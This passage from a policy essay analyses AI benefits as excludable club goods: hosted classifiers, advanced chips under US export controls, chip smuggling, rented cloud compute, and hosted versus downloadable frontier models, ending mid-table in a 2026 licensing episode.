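| Can the holder stop nonmembers? | No | Only until someone passes on a copy | Yes, one account at a time |
| Law and the switch | Little force once readers have the paper | The developer decides on release; a license is hard to enforce abroad | The developer runs it; a state can step in if it has the legal power |
| Leakage | Immediate | Possibly complete after one copy | Gradual, through borrowed or resold accounts |
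| Replacement | Unnecessary | Unnecessary once a copy is out | Depends on rival products and outsiders' skill |
| Cost of denial to members | Secrecy, so fewer outside checks on the method | Fewer outside users who find faults | Lost fees |
| Can members take it back? | No | No, though they can stop updates | Yes, at any time |

The published method is a public good because one reader's use of it doesn't limit another's and the laboratory can't recall the paper. Readers still need training examples, computing power and skilled people to build the classifier, so some states will benefit much more from the paper than others. But the coalition can't attract members by offering access to the method itself.

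The laboratory can control who gets the weights only once, when it decides whether to hand them over and to whom. If it posts them on a public website, it can no longer exclude anyone. It could instead give them only to the governments of the ten member states, but the weights could then leak from any of the ten, and a state that quits would still have its copy.

The hosted service is a club good. The laboratory can give accounts only to members and close the account of a state that leaves. Members can share the service without slowing each other's checks until the servers reach capacity. The exclusion is imperfect because an outsider with a borrowed account could submit many texts and train an imitation on the answers, but that takes time and the laboratory may notice the traffic.

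Hosting lowers w because users have to send every text they want checked to a server in another country, where the operator could read it or cut off their access. A government might be willing to download a classifier that it would never use as a service. Making a good easier to withhold can therefore make it less attractive to a state considering membership.

Withholding the classifier in any form can also harm the coalition's own members, a problem a swimming club doesn't face when it excludes outsiders. If models outside the coalition lack a good filter, people can misuse them against members too. Blomquist and colleagues make the related point that the benefits of safety measures cross borders.

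Television also varies in excludability. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019), a cryptography paper, lists satellite television as excludable and free-to-air television as non-excludable, although both could carry the same film. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes an AI developer's choice between a closed interface, restricted weights and open weights as an act of governance. He draws on legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical design regulates behavior, much as law does.

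The class of good therefore depends on how the benefit is delivered, and if it is available in several forms, on the most open one. A laboratory that charges for its hosted classifier can withhold little if the same weights are already on a public website. A laboratory can move from a service to a download, or from a download to a full description of the method, at any time, but it can't reverse either move.

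## Advanced chips

A coalition can withhold advanced chips more reliably than most other AI benefits. Nobody can copy a chip, and each one an outsider gets has to be transported from a factory. Since TSMC in Taiwan and its Dutch supplier ASML face so little competition, a buyer that TSMC turns away has few other suppliers. The seller also needs a government license for many destinations, so officials can refuse before the chip leaves.

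Chips also go out of date. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip has about 69% of the performance of a new one after a year, 48% after two years and 23% after four. A state that leaves the coalition keeps the chips it has bought, but it falls behind unless it can buy more. Members can therefore exclude it by refusing to sell it new chips, without taking back the old ones.

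Old chips still work, however, and better algorithms get more out of them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a frontier AI capability falls after it is first demonstrated. As hardware and algorithms improve, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. Withholding chips can therefore keep an outsider behind the frontier for as long as members continue to withhold them, but it only delays the outsider in reaching any given level of capability.

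### How a license rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A chip shipped from California needs an American license because it is leaving American territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, can also require a license for a chip that is shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai and never enters the United States, if the factory used American technology to make it. American law treats such a chip as the "direct product" of that technology. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened this power.

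For example, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the bureau put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its list of restricted parties. Factories that made chips for them then needed an American license to send the finished chips to their own customers.

A restricted buyer might get around the controls by ordering through an unknown design company. Factories and chip packagers therefore have to presume that an advanced logic chip is covered unless its designer has approved or authorized status, or they can prove that it isn't. In November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways they can prove this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in some friendly countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorized,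 so their orders face disruption unless they already have approved status.

These rules give a coalition something like the police force that states otherwise lack. The United States can stop sales by companies in other countries because those companies need American tools and customers. But it still needs some help from its allies. Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that they might stop cooperating if Washington treated its allies badly. Chinese chip makers could then catch up quickly.

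### The Diffusion Framework as a membership schedule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the clearest schedule so far of how many chips different countries could have, and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups.

The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips freely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists the allies as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, from Switzerland to Yemen, faced limits on how many they could buy.

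The bureau measured the limits in total processing performance, the combined computing power of the chips. To make the figures easier to read, they are usually converted into H100s, an Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard.

| Route for a country in the middle group | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | About 1,700 per company per year |
| Country allowance, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
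| The same, after an agreement between governments | About 100,000 |
| A local company with trusted status | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| A trusted company from an allied country | Up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25% outside the allied group altogether |

A local company that wanted trusted status had to meet strict security standards and show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Four American departments had to approve the company, and they strongly encouraged applicants to provide an assurance from their own government. Companies from allied countries had to meet 19 requirements, including staff vetting and protection of model weights. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home.

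The country allowance would have been a shrinking share of the world's computing power, as other countries bought without limit. CSIS argues that the allowance itself would have shrunk over time, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and fewer still by 2027. That is a little misleading, because the smaller number of better chips does the same amount of computing.

The framework included a way to raise a country's allowance but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, no stated path from the middle group to membership in the favored one. Poland, Portugal and Israel therefore had no specific steps they could take to join. Most of the conditions applied to companies and were meant to keep chips and model weights away from China. The framework did not require governments to limit or inspect AI development at home, whereas proposals that tie chips to safety rules would.

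The permission was also worth less than the chips, because a country with a higher allowance still has to pay for what it buys. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. If the country's companies value the chips at 30% more than their price, permission to buy another 50,000 is worth $375 million to them, and that value is the w in the joining condition.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. As a result, nobody found out whether these terms would have attracted governments.

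### The rules in December 2026

No later rule has put countries into tiers with allowances. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the framework on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Until then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with parent companies from China or other embargoed countries. The new rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a license if the seller files reports. The rule also covers foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

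The bureau lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export system, but not what a country could do to get better access. Governments therefore know more about the penalties for helping China than about any reward for joining the American side.

The United States grants rewards through individual deals. A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies, with federal support, offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and software. The largest deals have been with the Gulf states. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own, and to bring its rules against diversion closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company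 G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At CSIS's conversion rate, each authorization equals about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the framework's basic allowance for a whole country.

In deals like these, the United States can demand more than it can through a general rule, including things unrelated to AI. The Carnegie Endowment suggested requiring the Gulf states to end their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. It also doubted that American officials could negotiate dozens of such deals, since the Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one between Microsoft and G42. Holland & Knight reports that chips going to the Emirates still need a license unless only preapproved companies take part.

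China can't get the newest chips, but since January 2026 it has had a legal route to older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Sellers must certify that the exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test a sample before export. These conditions suit a rival good because they give domestic buyers priority.

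The more lenient policy applies only to exports from American territory, so chips made in Taiwan go to China through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. This revenue gives the government a reason to keep letting an outsider buy, whereas members of Nordhaus's climate club earn revenue by penalizing outsiders.

A congressional report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) counted 879,868 chips approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 11, 2026. All were H200s or a comparable chip from AMD. The sellers had requested approval for more than 3.4 million. Each of these chips is at least as powerful as an H100, so the approvals came to more than 17 times what the framework would have allowed India or Switzerland over three years.

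US approval of H200 sales to China has not guaranteed delivery. The Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports, and in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy that allows the sales.

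### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on. The best-known estimate of the total comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. They had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence, and the range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

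Prosecutions show only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. CSIS's figures imply a price of $25,000 a chip, which would make that about 6,400 chips, or less than 5% of the middle estimate for 2024.

Smuggling also shifts to other countries when export rules tighten. The United States restricted sales to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because chips were being diverted to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that restrictions there would push it to India, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. The Diffusion Framework was supposed to prevent this by limiting the number of chips in every middle-group country at once, but it exempted small orders. Thirty shell companies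 buying 1,700 chips each could have acquired more in one year than a country's three-year allowance. The Carnegie Endowment proposed lowering the exemption threshold to about 300 chips.

Officials also have to want to enforce the rules. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that in November 2026 Bessent complained publicly about the "leakage" of American chips to China and blamed the Commerce Department for delaying controls on suspected intermediaries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule, although Commerce issued it. If two departments of one government disagree this much about withholding chips, a coalition of twenty governments will find it even harder to act together.

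### Chinese chips as a substitute

The main substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. In early 2025 CSIS judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. This is an American official's estimate of a rival's capacity, and it is too old to describe output at the end of 2026.

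The figures can still show roughly how leakage and substitution combine. Suppose an outsider wants computing power equal to a million H100s in a year. It smuggles in 140,000 and makes 200,000 chips at home that are half as good, so it has the equivalent of 240,000 and is short by 76%. If members also license the sale of 500,000 H100s, the shortfall drops to 26%, a much larger reduction than smuggling provides. In both cases, effective denial would be lower than the shortfall because the outsider uses its first chips for its most valuable work.

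The United States has tried to withhold the substitute as well. In May 2025 the bureau issued guidance on the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the guidance amounts to a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing these chips that applies to foreigners as well as Americans. Washington can't enforce the ban inside China, but a data center operator in Malaysia or Brazil that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to comply.

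Beijing's refusal of the H200s is weak evidence that Chinese chips are now good enough. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, while their government limits imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. So the government seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. A state that turns down chips it could have won't accept obligations to get them, however much its companies would like to buy them.

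### Chips that report where they are

Once a chip leaves the country, officials mostly rely on paperwork to know where it is. A location check would let them verify this electronically. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and a trusted server sends the chip a random message, which it signs with the key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

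Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least 25 milliseconds for a chip's answer. The owner can add delays to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless somebody extracts the chip's key and answers from a computer near the server. Network delays also blur the result, so it is easier to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China than which side of a border it is on.

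Such checks would mainly reduce leakage. An exporter could learn within days that a shipment had moved and refuse the buyer's next order. Under current American rules, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, but an agency can't easily tell when that happens. A location check wouldn't reveal the change either, since a customer in Shenzhen can remotely use a chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur.

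A stronger mechanism would make the chip stop or slow down unless it receives a new authorization code every few months. Members could then withdraw the use of chips they had already sold, much as a laboratory can close an account on its hosted classifier, but with similar disadvantages. Buyers would pay less for a chip that a foreign government could switch off, and some would prefer a worse chip without that risk. The codes would also attract hackers, because anyone who stole the system for issuing them could shut down the members' own data centers.

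### Whether denial slows rivals or speeds up their substitutes

Supporters of the controls argue that the American lead is hardest to erode in chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) called compute "America's most defensible advantage", even after algorithms had become more efficient. CSIS argued that China still lacked the chips to run models like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek for large numbers of users, although DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had led many people to doubt the controls.

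Opponents answer that shutting American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to develop better chips. Kessler similarly defended the H200 sales as a way to strengthen American technology.

The events of 2026 count against this argument, because selling chips can keep a rival dependent only if the rival's government lets them in, and Beijing mostly didn't. Opponents of the controls imposed since 2022 can reply that those controls caused Beijing's policy, which is plausible but hard to test. Either way, China's decision to build substitutes now seems to depend little on whether Washington approves another shipment. How fast China can build them depends more on its access to chip-making machines, which a country can restrict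 while still selling chips.

The objection is stronger for countries in the middle. CSIS warned that states such as India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia might together build a less advanced but independent set of AI technologies. It also noticed a side effect of the Diffusion Framework, which controlled the weights of powerful models trained on American chips but exempted weights that the developer had published. A developer in such a country could escape that control by publishing its model's weights, so the framework would have encouraged the release of models that nobody could then withhold.

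### What the sellers give up

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, before it stopped shipping them. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule on foreign data centers to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue, because customers elsewhere were already waiting for more chips than the company could supply.

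Both could be right, since Jefferies estimated the sales at risk and Kress was counting the buyers who would make up for them. While chips are scarce, refusing a sale costs the seller only the difference between what the refused buyer and the next buyer would pay. If supply caught up with demand, the refused chip would stay unsold or never be made, and the seller would lose its whole profit on the sale. Denial therefore costs chip makers more in a slump than in a shortage, and a slump is also when they will lobby hardest against it.

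The cost also falls unevenly on members. It is borne by the few states whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines, while a member such as Portugal could support a total ban without losing a sale. In a coalition that relies on withholding chips, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands would provide most of the benefit being withheld, and each of them could weaken the restriction by selling to outsiders.

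## Remote cloud compute

A company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle fill data centers with chips and sell time on them. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet, the chips process them, and the provider sends back only the results.

Remote cloud compute resembles Buchanan's swimming pool more closely than any other AI benefit does. Many users share one facility and split its cost. Only account holders can use it, and the operator can close an account immediately. The facility also gets crowded, and a simple formula describes crowding on a computer.

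### Crowding on a shared machine

Suppose a shared machine can handle 100 jobs an hour, one at a time and in order of arrival. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the mean time from arrival to completion is 1/(100 − arrivals per hour) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | Delay to all the others if one more job arrives each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes in total |
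| 90 | 6 minutes | 1 hour in total |
| 98 | 30 minutes | 49 hours in total |
| 99 | 60 minutes | No limit |

At 50 jobs an hour, the machine is idle half the time, so a new member's jobs mostly fill idle minutes. At 98, it has almost no spare capacity to clear a burst of arrivals, and every extra job delays a long line of others. In the swimming pool example, each new member added the same amount of crowding, but here the first fifty members barely delay one another and the hundredth makes the queue grow without limit. A coalition with one machine can therefore admit members freely for a long time, but then has to stop rather abruptly.

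However, a new member that contributes capacity in proportion to its use makes the club better for everybody. When two states each run one of these machines separately at 90 jobs an hour, their jobs wait 6 minutes on average. If they feed both machines from a single queue, the wait drops to about 3 minutes, because one machine no longer stands idle while the other has a backlog.

The formula fits short jobs, such as running tests on a finished model. But training a frontier model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and no developer would start without reserving them in advance.

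### Priority, reservations and quotas

A club with a crowded machine has to decide whose work runs first, and that decision affects how much the club gains or loses by admitting another member.

One way is to give some members priority. Suppose founding members send 45 of the 90 jobs an hour, and their jobs always go first, interrupting other work if necessary. Their jobs then take 1.1 minutes on average, and everyone else's take 10.9. If newcomers add five lower-priority jobs an hour, the founders' jobs still take 1.1 minutes, but the lower-priority jobs take 21.8. The founders lose nothing by admitting any number of states on these terms, but low-priority access gives those states little reason to accept demanding obligations.

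Reservations give each group its own part of the machine. If the founders and the others each get a half that can handle 50 jobs an hour, both wait 12 minutes. This is twice as long as when they shared, because neither can use the other's idle time, but nobody else's work can slow theirs. A new member doesn't affect existing members while there are unsold slots. Once these run out, it can join only if someone gives up a slot. This makes reserved compute closer to a private good than to a club good.

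Quotas limit how much each member can use over a fixed period, such as a month. If nine members each run an average of ten jobs an hour, the average load is 90. A tenth member would push it to 100, so the club would have to cut everybody's quota to nine to keep the load at 90, and each existing member can see exactly how much capacity it would lose. But quotas don't control timing. If every laboratory saves its hours for the week before a deadline, the queue will be very long that week, even if the monthly total is reasonable.

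### Europe's shared supercomputers

Europe already runs a club like this. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. The European Union pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, and the host country or a consortium of countries pays the rest. EuroHPC funded half of JUPITER, a €500 million machine in Jülich, Germany, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each funded a quarter.

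Under the 2021 EU regulation that governs the undertaking, the Union's share of machine time is proportional to what it paid and can't exceed half. The countries that paid the rest divide the remaining time in proportion to their contributions. Researchers apply for the Union's share in regular calls, and reviewers assess their proposals. Each paying country allocates its own share.

This design reserves some computing time and awards the rest by competition. Crowding in the competition leads to more rejected proposals rather than longer waits. Suppose a call attracts requests for three times the hours available, and then a country joins whose researchers request a tenth as much as all the earlier applicants combined. If their proposals are equally good, the newcomers would win one hour in eleven, all from the Union's share. The host country's share would stay the same, so the states that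 paid most for a machine lose relatively little when the club grows.

Norway, Iceland, Turkey and several other countries outside the EU take part in EuroHPC. They qualify by associating with the EU's research program, Horizon Europe, or its digital program, which normally means paying into that program. Britain joined in 2024 for only the work that Horizon Europe funds. EuroHPC therefore offers different levels of access for different payments, but doesn't ask governments to accept limits on AI in return.

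Buying a share directly also gives a country some protection against exclusion. From 2021 to 2024, the EU denied Switzerland association with Horizon Europe because of a dispute over a wider treaty. Swiss researchers could still use LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, because Switzerland belonged to the consortium that had paid for half of it.

### Restricted firms in rented data centers

Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips in the mid-2020s, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips.

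The best-documented case involves INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article in Telepolis based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how the startup got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so the deal was much like INF Tech buying the chips and keeping them abroad. Telepolis also reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their language models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia.

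According to ServerNews' Russian article *Безоблачно*, ByteDance rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, and Chinese companies had been using restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that American officials have also accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. These are press accounts and allegations, not court findings. They suggest that large companies could rent computing power easily, but they don't show how much Chinese firms rented overall.

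### The law on remote access

Cloud companies worked for almost twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power isn't an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said so, reasoning that the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would change this by statute. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It would extend export controls to remote access where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's definition of remote access covers a foreign person who reaches a controlled item over a network from another location, so it would seem to apply to a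 chip in Virginia as well as one in Malaysia. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, supports the bill in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The bill had not become law by November 18, 2026, and it will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in January unless the Senate acts. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions to keep Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centers. It has better prospects. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defense bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

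The executive branch restricted remote access without waiting for Congress, through a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. INF Tech's deal would have exceeded that limit almost sevenfold.

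The rule also covers data center operators, including those that had no part in importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators already over the limit must get a license within 90 days, or by about February 17, 2027, to continue the service. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do.

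Remote compute is the easiest AI benefit to switch off, but it is unclear whether American law gives the bureau the power to order this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already restricted the supply of chips to data centers where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it has invited violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on the old advice have good reason to contest that claim.

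The rule also has gaps. Its text doesn't cover chips in data centers inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, and it doesn't count how long a customer uses the chips. A firm could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering the new limit. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The firm could also rent as many again in a second data center, provided the two weren't linked. Without a link, it would be hard to train one giant model across both centers but easy to run a finished one for more customers.

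### Who is behind the account

An operator can close an account in seconds, but it first has to know whose account it is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check their customers as banks do. Providers would verify identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile. The scheme would apply only above a threshold, set in total operations. Providers could calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill, without reading the customer's data. Counting total operations would also catch customers whom the November rule misses because they take longer to run the same computation.

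In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check their customers and report foreigners who train large models. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The November 2026 rule instead pursues customer checks through chip sales. Sellers must obtain information about how a foreign data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data center that protects its tenants' secrets may therefore be unable to buy more chips.

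The screening has to cover direct and indirect ownership, so checking the name on a contract isn't enough. Suppose a company in Singapore rents 2,000 chips, and a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it on behalf of a parent in Shanghai. The screening should identify the parent. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review notes, so a reseller can't lawfully pass on more than the limit to Chinese firms. But the reseller's customers may include other resellers, and with each one added, the operator has to rely more on information from companies that would lose money by telling the truth.

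In colocation, the operator supplies a building, electricity and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst who says such operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Confidentiality agreements with clients make it harder to find out. Malaysia's trade ministry was still gathering basic information about operators' customers in China after the US rule had taken effect.

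Officials can restrict access more easily once they can name a company, though the next reseller will presumably use a different name. On November 24, 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for diverting chips, on its trade blacklist with six related entities. Malaysia then arranged to tell data center operators not to house or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

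### What the host countries pay

Keeping someone from renting chips in a third country hurts both the country that hosts the data center and the companies that sell the chips. The new license requirement covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, which together have about 7 to 9% of the world's operating data center capacity, according to a bank's estimate in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Analysts expected delays in those countries and an advantage for American cloud companies, which are exempt.

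Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites the bank CIMB's estimate that the restrictions could lower the country's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed. A minister said Malaysia would comply anyway.

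A coalition should be careful about drawing conclusions from Malaysia's obedience. Malaysia needs American chips for all its data centers, while Chinese tenants account for only some of the business. It also had no part in making the policy it is carrying out and is offered nothing new in return. A host state that joined the coalition could help more, since it could use its own law to require operators to disclose their customers, as Malaysia plans to do for chips under American controls.

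### Renting instead of buying

Egan and Heim argue that renting out compute allows much finer control than exporting chips, because a cloud provider sees how much compute each customer uses and can reduce or end their access at any time.

Whether members rent or own their compute matters most to a coalition when one of them leaves. In the ten-state example, a state saves 7 a year by leaving. Suppose its compute is worth 8 a year. If it rents, it would lose the full 8 a year as soon as it left, so it stays. If it owns new chips, it loses nothing at first. As the chips age at the rate given earlier, its loss grows to about 2.5 a year after one year and 4.2 after two, and doesn't reach 7 until 5.7 years after it leaves.

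Closing a state's account doesn't undo work it has already finished, though. A state that has trained a model on the coalition's machines can download the weights before it loses access and keep them. Renting out compute therefore gives members leverage over a state's continuing needs, such as running models for millions of users or training its next model.

A foreign operator can cut off rented compute, just as it can cut off the hosted classifier. A hospital system or tax office that runs on it could stop working because of an unrelated dispute. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the coalition will cut it off unfairly, and that it would lose 30 if this happened. The expected loss is 3 a year, which reduces the value of the rental from 8 to 5. Since joining has a net cost of 7, the government would stay out.

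Some of America's allies share this fear. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) found that traditional partners were increasingly uneasy about relying on American technology, and that even close allies were calling for computing power from elsewhere. It recommended offering partners plenty of compute below the frontier and promoting technical ways to keep their data private. Privacy technology would address only part of the problem, because an operator that can't read a customer's data can still turn off the machine.

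A coalition could reassure its members by spreading machines across several states, or by requiring a vote and six months' notice before anyone loses access. It could also sell them shares like Switzerland's in LUMI. But each of these measures also gives a state that breaks its obligations more time to find another supplier. I expect most governments to insist on some such protection before moving anything important onto the shared machines, so a coalition that keeps the power to cut members off quickly can't expect them to depend on its machines.

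## Access to frontier models

Most people who use a frontier model never buy or rent a chip. They send text to the company that runs the model and get back an answer. Even a state without an AI industry can benefit this way, so a coalition could offer access to almost any new member. The value of that access depends on which of three goods the coalition offers.

### Using a model and possessing it

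The first good is use of a hosted model. The customer can ask for a translation, a legal analysis or a computer program, but can't change how the model works. As with the hosted classifier, the developer can close the customer's account at any time. So can a cloud company that resells the service, and a government may be able to order either to do so.

The second form of access is possession of the weights, which nobody can take back. A state that has them and enough compute can run the model on its own machines and train it further.

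The third good is use of a hosted version with fewer safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers that block many of those the models don't refuse. These safeguards also hinder legitimate work, such as when a security engineer may want the model to attack a program to check that a repair holds. The developer can switch off some safeguards for chosen customers and restore them later, though customers keep what they have learned. Anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards, so the second good includes the third.

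### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic launched one model in two versions. In the announcement, Anthropic described one version, Claude Fable 5, as its most capable generally available model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request to Fable that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looked like an attempt to copy Fable. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

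Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program Anthropic had started in April for organizations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either version inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both versions for all customers, including Americans.

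On June 26, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) cites a report that the partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both versions.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
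|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Customers worldwide | Glasswing partners |
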